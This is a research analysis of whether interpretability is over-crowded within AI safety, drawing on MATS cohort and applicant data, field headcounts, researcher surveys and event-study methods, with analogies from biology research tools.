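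MATS's *Winter 2024* page lists 63 fellows in the Winter 2023–24 cohort. Interpretability featured in 52% of their final presentations and took up the first day of a two-day symposium. Mechanistic interpretability alone featured in 37%. MATS concluded that it was over-represented and planned to give more places to evaluations, scalable oversight and control.

MATS held that the value of adding a mentor depends on which mentors it has already chosen for similar or complementary work, which is close to the definition of crowding. It also worried that a program of about 60 scholars could unintentionally steer a field that it estimated at about 500 technical researchers.

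A year later, MATS "deliberately rebalanced" the Winter 2024–25 cohort away from interpretability. The table shows how each track fared. "Agency" covers theories of how ideal agents behave and interact.

| Track | Would-be mentors | Accepted mentors | Acceptance rate | Scholars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 24 (28%) | 7 (18%) | 29% | 18 (23%) |
| Oversight and control | 18 (21%) | 11 (29%) | 61% | 24 (31%) |
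| Evaluations | 14 (16%) | 8 (21%) | 57% | 17 (22%) |
| Governance | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 40% | 8 (10%) |
| Agency | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 40% | 10 (13%) |
| All tracks | 86 | 38 | 44% | 77 |

Interpretability had the most would-be mentors and the lowest acceptance rate. At the overall acceptance rate of 44%, it would have had ten or eleven mentors instead of seven. It accounted for 28% of would-be mentors, the same as its share of conference papers in the AI Safety Research Tracker, so the mix of would-be mentors before MATS made its selection looked much like the published field.

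The numbers are small enough that a gap this wide would appear about one time in ten even if interpretability applicants had the same chance of acceptance as everyone else. MATS's own account of a deliberate change is therefore stronger evidence than the acceptance rates.

Hostility from the advisers is an unlikely explanation, since six of the twelve worked on some kind of interpretability. MATS did not publish average scores by track, so it is unclear whether interpretability applicants scored lower, or scored about the same and lost out when MATS used the middle band to add variety. Only in the second case would MATS have judged that the topic already had enough people.

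MATS's cut to interpretability was smaller for scholars than for mentors, because the interpretability mentors it kept had larger groups. They supervised an average of 2.6 scholars each, compared with 2.2 in oversight and control and 1.3 in governance.

Rebalancing did not make the cohort less concentrated. The effective number of topics, out of a possible five, was 4.8 among would-be mentors, 4.7 among accepted mentors and 4.4 among scholars. Oversight and control replaced interpretability as the largest track, and its share of scholars was slightly larger than interpretability's share of would-be mentors.

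Interpretability's share of the MATS program had partly recovered by early 2026. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd said the current program was about 27% evaluations, 26% interpretability and 18% oversight and control. The host had asked about mentors, but Kidd didn't say whether the shares referred to mentors or fellows. Either way, interpretability's share had risen, from 18% of mentors or 23% of scholars.

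Kidd argued for spreading people across many approaches, because some may fail and others depend on separate work succeeding. He also thought some of the field's central lines of research still needed more people, so his argument doesn't imply that every popular topic has enough.

### Applicants to each topic in summer 2026

The most detailed breakdown of applicants by topic is in an unsigned analysis, dated 10 May 2026, that uses application records to examine how MATS (2026) selected its summer fellows. One part, MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, sorts 34 streams into groups. A person counts as "ranked" in a group if at least one of its streams put them on its list, which did not guarantee an offer.

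| Group | Streams | People who applied to at least one | People per stream | Ranked | Ranked per stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 76 | 41 (6.8%) | 5.1 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 64 | 60 (8.6%) | 5.5 |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 48 | 59 (9.4%) | 4.5 |
| Security | 2 | 142 | 71 | 4 (2.8%) | 2.0 |
| Miscellaneous | 1 | 178 | 178 | 4 (2.2%) | 4.0 |

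Of the three large groups, interpretability had the most applicants per stream and the lowest ranking rate, which is the number of people ranked per stream divided by the number of applicants per stream. Interpretability streams ranked 5.1 people each, more than control and oversight streams but slightly fewer than capability-evaluation streams. Interpretability's lower rate than control and oversight therefore comes entirely from having more applicants per stream. About a quarter of its gap with capability evaluations comes from ranking fewer people per stream, and the rest comes from having more applicants per stream.

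The number of applicants per stream also depends on how many streams there were, so a program's choice of mentors can change the ratio considerably. If there had been 13 interpretability streams, as there were for control and oversight, the same 604 people would have averaged about 46 per stream, slightly fewer than in control, although more streams would probably have attracted some extra applicants.

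Security is another example. It seldom comes up in complaints about crowding in alignment research, yet its streams had nearly as many applicants each as interpretability streams and a ranking rate less than half as high. The rate is very uncertain because it comes from only two streams and four ranked people, but it shows that competition for places can be fierce in a small topic.

#### People are not applications

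The table counts people, most of whom applied to several streams. MATS's *B9 — Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* groups 1,059 applicants by the number of streams they chose. Its averages imply about 8.4 streams per person, or nearly 8,900 applications. The 15% who chose more than 15 streams sent about 40% of them.

Dividing 604 people by eight streams therefore gives the lowest possible average number of applications per stream. If each person had applied to two of the eight, the streams would have averaged 151 applications each. The published tables do not show how many interpretability streams each person chose, so the topics could rank differently by actual applications per stream.

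The totals also overlap because some people applied to streams in more than one group. About 57% of the 1,059 people applied to at least one stream in interpretability, 59% in control and oversight, and 66% in capability evaluations. By this measure, interpretability was the least popular of the three large groups, even though it had the most applicants per stream.

First choices would be a better measure of demand, because each person has only one. MATS asked applicants to list streams in order of preference. According to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, 40 of the 108 people who accepted an offer joined their first choice, and 66 joined one of their top three. Counting applicants' first choices by topic would show what newcomers want most, but there seems to be no published count.

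#### Gaps in the 2026 data

The biggest omission is Neel Nanda's stream, which selects people separately. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) lists a December deadline and a five-week online phase for about 32 people, only some of whom would continue. If 95 people had applied to Nanda's stream and to no other interpretability stream, interpretability would have drawn as many people as capability evaluations. The number of applicants to his stream does not appear to be public.

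The separation isn't complete, because 23 of Nanda's trainees also entered the main process. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that 13 of them were ranked, although some of those rankings may have come from Nanda. People who had trained in interpretability may therefore have made other streams more competitive.

Screening removed many applicants before they could choose a stream. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* starts with 2,203 people, of whom 804 reached the stream stage, though other parts of the analysis put that number at 1,059. Either way, the figures for individual topics leave out more than half of the original applicants. The screening scores also gave less credit for research experience far from an applicant's chosen streams, so people changing fields may be under-represented.

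Grouping the streams required judgement too. Team Shard, a stream whose mentor Alex Turner helped develop activation steering, counts under both interpretability and control. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* shows that the stream ranked 12 people. Without it, the number of people ranked in interpretability could fall from 41 to as few as 29. Steering has no group of its own, so these data cannot show how many people applied to work on it.

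Even without these problems, the difference in ranking rates is uncertain. The 95% Wilson intervals are 5.0% to 9.1% for interpretability and 7.4% to 11.9% for control and oversight. The analysis also has small internal errors. For example, the number of interpretability applicants is 593 in the text but 604 in the table, though using the lower number would only change the ratio from 76 to 74 people per stream.

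### Why people choose a stream

#### The mentor's reputation

An applicant may care more about who runs a stream than about its topic. In Winter 2023–24, acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33% depending on the mentor, a thirteenfold difference. By comparison, the rates for the three large groups in summer 2026 differed by less than half. A topic with one or two famous mentors can therefore look crowded even if its other streams have few applicants.

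Neel Nanda's MATS stream is the clearest case where career prospects might attract applicants. Nanda writes in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* that he leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and that seven former scholars now do interpretability research at leading AI companies. Someone who wanted such a job might apply even if they would rather study something else.

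The topic of a stream can also change while its mentor stays the same. Nanda told applicants for the winter 2026 program that he had become fairly pessimistic about fully reverse-engineering models and was more interested in their high-level properties and in practical uses of interpretability. By summer 2026, his stream's description included methods that do not look inside a model, such as reading its written reasoning. A steady number of applicants through that change would suggest that the mentor mattered more than the topic. Testing this would require yearly application totals for Nanda's stream.

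#### The cost of applying

Some streams take much longer to apply to than others. Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a research problem. Everyone who completed that task showed real interest in interpretability, but many interested people with jobs or exams probably never started. A stream with a short form could attract a larger but less committed group of applicants.

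*My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* (2026) describes an applicant who spent 20 to 25 hours answering 14 questions for nine streams in the autumn 2026 round. Eight streams rejected the applicant, and one, run by OpenAI's safety team, accepted. The applicant now recommends applying to three to five streams and favouring those with several mentors, since one set of answers reaches every mentor in the stream. If many people follow that advice, large joint streams will look more popular regardless of what they study.

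MATS's advice to applicants has changed as well. For the winter 2026 round, MATS urged people to apply to every stream that interested them, on its page *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*. By autumn, according to the same applicant, MATS officially advised that applying to more streams did little to improve results. This change alone could reduce the number of applications per stream.

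The applicant wrote one essay about natural language autoencoders, which many people were discussing at the time, and later regretted choosing a subject that so many others might pick. They advise future applicants to choose a less common one. Competition for places may therefore push some people away from popular topics, although one person's experience cannot show how often that happens.

#### Skills that fit the topic

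Applicants who suit one research topic don't necessarily suit another. In the summer 2026 data, mathematics score was the strongest predictor of whether an interpretability stream ranked an applicant. With other scores equal, an applicant whose mathematics score was one standard deviation higher had about three times the odds of being ranked. Mathematics scores made almost no difference for capability evaluations.

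A strong mathematician might therefore contribute more to interpretability than to evaluations, even with more competition there. This estimate comes from only 325 applicants with complete scores, and it reflects which applicants mentors chose, who may not be the ones who would have done the best research.

### Why the share of scholars is a poor measure of trends

Interpretability's share of the three MATS cohorts was 52%, then 23%, then 26%, but the first two figures use different measures. The 52% is a share of presentations, while the 23% is a share of scholars grouped by their mentor's track. A scholar with an oversight mentor can still give a talk that uses interpretability, so part of the apparent fall may come from the change of measure.

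The rest reflects a policy decision as well as any change in interest. MATS announced that it would support less mechanistic interpretability, then accepted fewer than a third of the interpretability researchers who wanted to be mentors. The fall in interpretability's share of scholars after that decision is therefore weak evidence that newcomers had lost interest. The later rise could also reflect better-rated mentors, larger groups or a change in MATS's priorities.

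Kidd said in January 2026 that MATS had also replaced its old topic-based tracks with ones based more on the type of work, such as empirical research and theory, so interpretability no longer has its own track. MATS's *Autumn 2026* page then added tracks for biosecurity and for founding organisations and building the field. Extra places in the new tracks would lower interpretability's share even if the number of people in interpretability did not fall.

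Yearly totals will also jump for a reason unrelated to topic, because MATS (2026) is moving to three cohorts a year.

The share of mentor applicants working on interpretability would be a better guide to interest among established researchers, because they apply before MATS selects its mentors. Some researchers might still not apply if they expected a rejection. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors, up from 87 in the previous round, but MATS does not seem to have published a breakdown by track for any round except Winter 2024–25.

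Another option is to repeat the count of presentations. MATS (2025) put the talks and posters from its summer 2025 symposium online, and every scholar contributed to the poster session. Sorting them by the rules used in Winter 2023–24 would give a figure comparable with the 52%, since both would count presentations. The new figure would still measure what MATS supported.

### Applicants per place

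Competition for MATS as a whole seems to have increased. The next table divides the number of completed applications by cohort size. The application counts come from MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, another part of the unsigned analysis, and the cohort sizes come from MATS's own pages. The Winter 2023–24 row uses MATS's earlier figure of 429 applicants.

| Cohort | Applications | Places | Applications per place |
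|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 7 |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | about 90 | 13 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 77 | 11 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 15 |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | No total found | – |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 120 | 18 |

Part of the last increase may come from a change in what counts as an application. In January 2026, Kidd recalled that the previous program had accepted 4% to 5% of people who filled in the first form, but nearly 7% of those who then applied to streams. The 1,454 applications for summer 2025 match the second rate, since 98 places are 6.7% of 1,454. The 2,210 applications for summer 2026 seem to include everyone who completed the first stage.

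If first forms are counted in both years, the number of applicants may not have grown at all between summer 2025 and the next summer. A selection rate of 4% to 5% implies that between 1,960 and 2,450 people applied for the 98 places in summer 2025. MATS's advice page for applicants gives a rate of 4% to 7%, which covers both ways of counting.

None of these totals separates topics, so they cannot show that interpretability has taken too many people from other work.

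### Other training programs

Figures by topic from a second program would help show whether MATS is typical. SPAR, which pairs people with mentors for part-time projects, and AI Safety Camp, where small teams work on a shared project, do not seem to have published applicant counts by topic. The same is true of Anthropic's fellowship program. Kidd recalled that it admitted about 2% of applicants and attributed the low rate to the company's famous name, but he gave no breakdown by topic.

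A list of projects from any of these programs would show what mentors offered. For an analyst to measure demand, a program would need to publish how many people applied to each project, how many projects each person chose, and how many places were available. With the same figures from several rounds, the analyst could see whether applicants moved towards a topic before mentors did, or only after more places opened.

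## What do headcounts and surveys of researchers show?

In September 2025, about one in five people in technical AI safety worked at an organisation focused on interpretability. The figure drops to about one in seven if Anthropic, whose safety staff work on many topics, is counted in another category. In surveys, researchers have rated some interpretability work very promising and some much less so, but nobody seems to have asked them where one more person would add the most.

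### Counting people by organisation

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese lists about 70 organisations that do technical AI safety work and estimates the number of full-time equivalents at each. The organisations still active in 2025 have 604 in total. McAleese assigns each organisation to a single category. The ten in interpretability have 122 full-time equivalents, or 20.2% of the total, including 40 at Anthropic and 29 at the start-up Goodfire.

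Anthropic's safety staff also work on training methods, evaluations and monitoring, so it is unlikely that all 40 do interpretability research. Moving them to another category leaves 82 people, or 13.6%. (If the total includes three closed organisations that are still in the table, the two shares are 19.4% and 13.0%.)

The opposite problem affects Google DeepMind. All 30 of its people are under miscellaneous research, even though the company has a mechanistic interpretability team. If f is the fraction of Anthropic's 40 who work on interpretability and g is the fraction of Google DeepMind's 30, the share is

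(82 + 40f + 30g) / 604.

The share of researchers working on interpretability can range from 13.6% to 25.2%, depending only on how the analyst treats two companies. If half of the group at each company works on interpretability, the share is 19.4%, so the original figure may be about right because its two errors roughly cancel.

The staff numbers are also rough. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made an intuitive guess. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, and McAleese agreed that the figures for the large companies might be too low. Another reader noticed that estimates for past years had risen with each revision, and suggested that the true current total could be 1.5 to 2 times the estimate. Interpretability's share would then fall to between 10% and 13% if all the missing people worked on other topics, but it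 would not change if they had the same mix of topics as those counted.

McAleese's count of 122 interpretability researchers is probably much too low. Arb Research's estimates for individual agendas imply at least 354, partly because they do not depend on how a researcher's employer is classified. McAleese's count is therefore a better guide to the size of dedicated interpretability organisations than to the number of people doing this research.

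#### Why the past figures are less reliable

The count uses each organisation's 2025 staff size for every year since it was founded, so Google DeepMind adds 30 safety researchers to the 2010 total. The estimate for 2015 is about 50 people, but a researcher who was active then remembered at most 30, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. Inflated early totals make growth look slower, so the post's figure of 21% a year may be too low.

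Founding dates give some information about recent change without that assumption. Of the 15 organisations in the table founded in 2024, six are in interpretability. Those six have 57 of the 83 people now working at the 15, and Goodfire has half of the 57. None of the five organisations founded in 2025 is in interpretability. New organisations therefore favoured the topic heavily for one year, but the numbers are small and leave out hiring by older organisations.

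### What researchers call promising

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes a 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers. AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, recruited them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, so a response rate can't be calculated. Respondents rated research directions on a five-point scale from "very unpromising" to "very promising". They rated evaluations and interpretability highest, followed by methods for controlling or adjusting current models, then plans to have AI do the alignment research, and finally theory.

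These ratings do not measure crowding, because a respondent can think a topic is very promising and also think enough people work on it. Respondents did doubt that existing research covered the range of plausible approaches well. AE Studio suspects that researchers favour evaluations and interpretability because progress there is easier to measure and brings more prestige. The survey did not test that explanation, and AE Studio acknowledges its own interest in neglected approaches.

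The survey also asked people to predict how the alignment community would rate each direction, and their predictions were accurate. If researchers had been following interpretability because they overestimated their peers' enthusiasm for it, the predicted ratings should have been higher than the actual ones. The accurate predictions are evidence against that kind of herding, but they can't rule out herding in general, since respondents may have formed their opinions by listening to one another.

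#### The 2025 expert survey

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a more detailed survey a year later. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) divided technical research into 105 sub-areas. The survey ran from December 2024 to March 2025, and 53 of the 515 researchers invited provided ratings, a response rate of 10.3%.

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each sub-area on a scale from 1 to 5. The first, on importance, was that solving its main problems and using the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that "an additional targeted investment of approximately $10 million over the next two years" would produce significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings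 to get a "promise" score, and ranked the 76 sub-areas that had at least three ratings on each statement.

The tractability question comes close to measuring crowding because it is about what extra money would achieve on top of existing work. But respondents judged each sub-area separately and did not have to say in which one the same money would achieve more. The money could also be spent on computing power instead of researchers.

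Ratings of interpretability varied widely by sub-area. "Validating and applying interpretability methods" ranked 13th, with average ratings of 4.38 for importance and 4.00 for tractability, and its raters largely agreed. "Feature and circuit analysis", which includes much of mechanistic interpretability as well as steering, ranked 60th, with averages of 3.43 for importance and 3.17 for tractability. It was the second most disputed sub-area in the survey.

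The two sides of that dispute were far apart. Seven people rated the importance of feature and circuit analysis, and their average rating was 3.43. The published average and variance fit only two possible sets of ratings: 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 or 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1. Either way, four or five people agreed that the work was important, two or three disagreed, and nobody was neutral, so the average describes none of them well.

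Seven or eight ratings are also too few to show which of the two sub-areas ranks higher. Their importance ratings differ by 0.95 points, with a standard error of about 0.7 if the ratings are independent, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Still, general loyalty to interpretability is unlikely to explain the gap, because respondents rated only categories that matched their expertise, and mostly the same people probably rated both sub-areas.

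The results fit Google DeepMind's later shift from sparse autoencoders towards practical uses of interpretability. Its team also argues that people trained in mechanistic interpretability have skills that transfer well to neglected problems outside the topic's traditional scope. If so, the field could relieve any crowding by moving experienced researchers to those problems, without waiting for newcomers to choose other topics.

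#### The search for a 2026 survey

There seems to be no published 2026 survey that asks researchers how to divide people among technical safety topics. The nearest attempt is a set of polls in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026), which were put to a panel of 14 alignment researchers and then opened to EA Forum readers in July. One poll asked whether research on how language models learn is underrated compared with work on giving them specific behaviours. Some research on how models learn counts as interpretability, but "underrated" could refer to its reputation, its funding or the number of people doing it.

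Brazilek and colleagues planned to publish the panel's and readers' answers in a later report. One reader declined to take part, saying that his answers could range from strong agreement to strong disagreement depending on how the terms were defined. Another changed an answer after learning from a comment what the question meant.

### How to ask about the next researcher

A survey could measure crowding directly with a question such as "If one more competent researcher could spend a year on any of these topics, where would that person add most?" The wording has to make clear that the question is about the value of adding resources. In a poll comparing two broad kinds of AI risk, Brazilek and colleagues specified that they meant "where the next dollar is best spent", not which area mattered more overall. The wording of a question about adding or removing resources should also make clear whether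 the total is fixed, since otherwise respondents can ask for more of everything.

Asking for relative values would provide more information than asking for a single choice. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* asked blog readers with experience in alignment, especially grantmaking, how much various goods were worth relative to one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a program like MATS. It kept 50 of the 61 responses. In the median answer, one such researcher was worth the same as $125,000 given to a good grantmaker. The survey did not distinguish between research topics, but the method could. If most respondents said that one more researcher on AI control was worth the same as 1.5 more researchers on interpretability, that would be direct evidence that they considered interpretability crowded relative to control.

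It also matters which researcher a survey asks about. The grantmaking survey specified an average graduate, not the last person admitted. In the comments, someone familiar with MATS pointed out that the survey's median, rounded to $100,000, was four to five times the cost of adding a place to the program. Another reader replied that the next person admitted would usually be weaker than the average graduate. The first commenter answered that applicants can't be ranked on a single scale because mentors look for different things, and that an extra place sometimes lets MATS support another mentor. A survey on crowding should therefore specify the newcomer's experience and whether a mentor is available.

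#### Respondents' own specialities

People tend to think their own topic needs more researchers. Suppose a fraction p of respondents work on a topic, and a fraction b of all respondents name their own topic whatever the evidence. If u is the share that the topic would get from everyone else, its share of the answers is

bp + (1 − b)u.

Suppose a survey asks researchers which of 17 topics most needs more people, and 28% of respondents work on interpretability, matching its share of papers in the AI Safety Research Tracker. If half of all respondents name their own topic and the rest spread their answers evenly, interpretability gets 17% of the answers, compared with 6% if nobody favoured their own work. The largest topic would rank as the one most in need of people simply because it already had the most.

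Publishing the survey answers separately for each speciality would be better than excluding specialists, who know best which problems remain open and which methods have disappointed. If interpretability researchers and outsiders both preferred that the next researcher work on another topic, the case that interpretability is crowded would be much stronger than if only outsiders did.

In the 2025 survey, O'Brien and colleagues asked people to rate only the categories they knew, partly so that any such bias would affect every topic about equally. This works only if specialists in different topics exaggerate by similar amounts. The researchers couldn't check this because the survey was anonymous, and they suggest recording respondents' areas of expertise next time.

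### Stated priorities and actual staff

The next table matches some of McAleese's categories with the closest sub-areas in the 2025 expert survey. A rank of 1 is best, and the median covers only sub-areas with enough ratings.

| Category | Full-time equivalents | Share of staff | Matching sub-areas | Median rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 | 20.2% | 7 | 40 |
| Evaluations | 100 | 16.6% | 8 | 10 |
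| AI control | 11 | 1.8% | 1 | 15 |
| Multi-agent alignment | 11 | 1.8% | 6 | 13.5 |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1.3% | 2 | 56 |

Interpretability has 11 times as many people as multi-agent alignment, which deals with AI systems that interact with one another, but a much worse median rank. This is weak evidence that extra money would have done more in multi-agent research than in interpretability in early 2025. Each rating comes from only a handful of specialists, and the headcount and survey categories do not match exactly. For example, the survey's interpretability category excludes research on the mechanisms of language model reasoning, which ranked 12th. Agent foundations has the fewest people in the table and the worst rank, so a small headcount alone does not show that experts consider a topic neglected.

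Expert documents are harder to compare with staffing. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July. It names three priorities that the past year's developments have made critical: preventing misuse and limiting its harm, the safety of powerful models that anyone can download, and developing evaluations and control methods that still work when an AI system resists oversight.

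Unlike a survey, a list of priorities agreed by a group doesn't record how many contributors supported each item or how strongly. Contributors also didn't have to say which topic should have fewer researchers in return. McAleese's count was already ten months old when the list was published, so its figure of 11 people under AI control in 2025 cannot show that the field ignored advice published in 2026.

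The priorities are also problems to solve, while interpretability is a method for studying models. Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, addresses the third priority but would be classed as interpretability in a count by method. A fair comparison would require labeling each person's work by both problem and method, and no headcount seems to include both labels.

Even a clear mismatch might not mean that a priority needs more researchers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the science of child safety as comparatively mature. Its contributors think progress now depends mainly on common standards, wider adoption and safeguards that people cannot easily remove. Hiring more scientists might therefore help less than getting companies to use existing methods.

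## How could a surge caused by tools be told apart from one caused by funding?

A surge caused by a tool should be strongest in the work that the tool makes easier, while one caused by funding should be strongest among the people who received the money. The total number of papers can't distinguish the two causes, because both can produce the same growth.

A simple model shows why. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, treats a scientist's decision to compete for money in a new area as a comparison of rewards and costs:

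V = W − C.

W is the funding the scientist can expect to win, and C is the cost of entering, including new equipment and the effort of learning an unfamiliar subject. A grant program raises W, and a free tool lowers C. If the tool saves a scientist as much as the grant would have added, V rises by the same amount and the same people enter. An analyst therefore has to look at who entered, when, and what they worked on.

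### What each explanation predicts

| Evidence | If a tool caused the surge | If funding caused the surge |
|---|---|---|
| Start of growth | Soon after the release, first in forum posts and preprints | After the awards, with a delay for hiring and for the research itself |
| New entrants | Students and outsiders, many without grants | Grant holders and the people they hire |
| Choice of work | Models and methods that the tool supports | Anything the grant program covers, whether or not the tool supports it |
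| Acknowledgements and citations | Software, open models or shared data | Funders and grant numbers |
| Cost per paper | Falls | Stays level or rises |
| When the money ends | Little change while the tool stays free | Fewer staff, then fewer papers |
| When the tool disappoints | The topic shrinks even if funding continues | Researchers switch methods and the topic holds up |

Acknowledgements are the weakest of these signs, because an author may thank a funder for a project that would have happened anyway, or cite a popular software library that saved only an afternoon of work. They are more useful for grouping papers than for determining why the papers were written.

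Cost per paper can mislead too. AI help with writing and coding lowers it on every topic, so a topic's cost per paper has to be compared with that of other topics over the same period. Funding can also attract unusually productive people. Myers found that this might more than offset the extra cost of paying scientists to work on chosen topics, in which case the cost per paper would not rise.

A loss of funding shows up in payrolls before it shows up in publications. Tham (2020) studied laboratories whose US National Institutes of Health grants lapsed when renewal was delayed. Over the two years around a delay, these laboratories cut spending by more than 20% in an average month and by more than 90% at the lowest point, mostly by paying staff less. Laboratories with other grants cut less. An analyst who counted papers just after a grant ended could easily miss the change, because work done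 before the cut would still be coming out.

### How an event study works

An event study compares how a topic changed after a dated event, such as a software release or a round of grants, with how topics unaffected by the event changed over the same period. The analyst should choose the date and the comparison topics before looking at the results. Good comparison topics appear at the same conferences and were growing at a similar rate before the event.

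The next step is to count the papers on each topic in each period. Half-years are often a sensible choice, because monthly counts of a small topic jump around too much. If nᵢₜ is the number of papers on topic i in period t, a standard model for its expected value is

ln E[nᵢₜ] = aᵢ + bₜ + Σₖ βₖDᵢₜₖ.

The topic effect, aᵢ, accounts for some topics always having more papers than others. The period effect, bₜ, accounts for anything that raises every topic's paper count at once, such as a conference accepting more papers. Dᵢₜₖ equals 1 when topic i experienced the event and period t is k periods after it, and 0 otherwise. Negative values of k are periods before the event. The analyst leaves out k = −1, the last period before the event, so that every βₖ measures the change relative to that period. Raising e to the power βₖ expresses this change as a ratio.

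The values of βₖ before the event are a check on the method. They should be close to zero if the topic and its comparisons had been growing at the same rate. A steady climb towards the event means that something else was already driving the topic, or that people expected the event. The values after the event show the size of the change and how long it lasted.

Usually only one topic experiences the event, so ordinary standard errors can be unreliable. A simple remedy is to repeat the calculation for each comparison topic as if the event had happened there, then compare the results with the affected topic's change. With the AI Safety Research Tracker's 17 topics, the affected topic would have a 1 in 17 (6%) chance of showing the largest change even if the event had no effect, assuming every topic was equally likely to show it. Narrower topics would lower that chance but leave fewer papers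 in each.

#### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a topic had 30 papers in the year before a tool's release and 90 in the year after it, while the comparison topics together doubled from 300 to 600. The topic tripled, but it would have reached 60 if it had only kept pace with the others. The estimated effect is

(90/30) / (600/300) = 1.5,

or 30 papers more than expected. Half of the topic's growth came from whatever was raising all the topics. In the model, β would be ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

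The calculation has to use ratios, because subtracting the comparison topics' gain of 300 papers from the topic's gain of 60 would give −240, wrongly suggesting that the tool had slowed the topic's growth.

Adding one earlier year shows whether the topic was already growing faster than the comparisons. If the topic had 15 papers that year and the comparisons had 150, both doubled before the release, and the check finds no earlier difference in growth. But if the topic had only 10 papers, it tripled while the comparisons doubled. The model's value for that year would be −0.41, so the three values would lie on a straight line through the release, with no visible effect from the tool.

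Even without an earlier trend, the evidence would be weak. If the papers are independent random events, the 95% interval for the ratio of 1.5 runs from 0.97 to 2.32, which narrowly includes 1, meaning no effect. Real counts usually vary more, because one research group can produce several papers at once.

The analyst also can't tell from the ratio whether the 30 extra papers came from the tool or from a grant awarded in the same month. To find out, the analyst has to divide the topic into work the tool supports and work it doesn't. Suppose the tool works with only one family of open models. Papers on those models rose from 10 to 60, and papers on all other models rose from 20 to 30. Work that the tool supports grew sixfold, while the rest grew more slowly than the comparison topics. That pattern suggests the tool caused the surge, unless the grant was also for work on those models.

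It also suggests that some researchers merely switched models. The unsupported work is ten papers short of the 40 it would have reached by doubling, and the supported work is 40 papers above its expected 20. Up to ten of those 40 extra papers may have replaced work on other models, which leaves the same net gain of 30.

### Cheaper access in other sciences

#### Cells and tissue collections

The most detailed evidence concerns biological resource centres, which store cells, DNA and micro-organisms, check their identity and send them to any qualified scientist who asks. Without such a centre, a scientist may have to request a sample from the laboratory that developed it, which could be a rival.

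Furman and Stern (2010), in *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, used three collections that moved to a large American centre for reasons unrelated to demand. Two moved because the institutes that held them were short of money, and the third because the scientist in charge changed jobs. Furman and Stern traced 108 papers that had first described materials in these collections, matched each with a closely related paper from the same journal, and compared yearly citations before and after the move.

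Apart from any effect of the move, the papers linked to the collections received 112% more citations a year than their matches. Their citations then rose by more than 70% after the move. Someone with data only from the later years would have found that these papers had about 3.6 times as many citations as their matches, and might have credited all of the difference to the centre. Most of the difference existed because these materials were already more important.

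Furman and Stern's estimates of the effect of access ranged from 57% to 135%, depending on the model. One estimate fell from 125% to 68% when they allowed the linked papers to have their own time trend. They found no clear upward trend in the nine years before the move. Citations were about 40% above the expected level soon afterwards and more than 125% above it ten years later, so an analyst who stopped after two years would have missed much of the effect.

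Researchers might have been citing these papers in place of similar ones. To test this, Furman and Stern checked closely related papers by the same authors and found that those gained citations too. They also repeated the analysis without the matched papers, relying on differences in when each material moved and how old its paper was. The effect was about the same size as in the version with a separate trend. An analyst could copy this design where a software tool adds support for different models at different dates.

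Wider access broadened the research. The number of institutions citing a paper for the first time rose by 98%. Citations from papers covering several scientific fields rose by more than 150%, while citations from single-field papers fell slightly.

#### Patented mice

A change in patent terms provides a second test. According to slides from a lecture at the Collège de France, the chemical company DuPont controlled broad patents on two research tools: the Oncomouse, which was engineered to develop cancer, and Cre-lox mice. Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues explain that Cre-lox mice let scientists switch genes on in particular types of cell. DuPont imposed strict licences and asked for a share of the income from later discoveries, even when the users were academics.

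In the late 1990s, the NIH reached agreements that relaxed these terms for academic researchers. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared citations to papers describing mice covered by the agreements with citations to papers on other engineered mice. Follow-on research increased significantly after the agreements, and most of the increase came from researchers exploring a wider range of directions.

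The new entrants also fit the predictions for a tool. AcaWiki's *Of mice and academics*, a summary of the study, reports that most of the extra citations came from researchers who had not cited the original mouse paper before. The work appeared in new journals and used new keywords. Before the agreement, scientists had rarely shared Cre-lox mice outside the patent terms, and citations to these mice in basic research journals rose especially strongly after it. If a software tool causes a surge, growth should likewise be greatest in the experiments that were hardest to run before its release.

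#### A cheap motion sensor

Teodoridis, in *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, studied the Microsoft Kinect, a motion sensor sold for a games console. Hackers made it usable for other purposes, which suddenly lowered the cost of motion-sensing research. Research teams then had less need for motion-sensing specialists. Specialists from other areas began working with generalists on this research, and their work combined ideas from a wider range of subjects.

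The Kinect case suggests that a newcomer to a topic may coauthor a paper with someone who already publishes on it, so counting only papers whose authors are all new would miss many entrants. It is better to count each author who has never published on the topic before.

#### Wider topics in a narrower field

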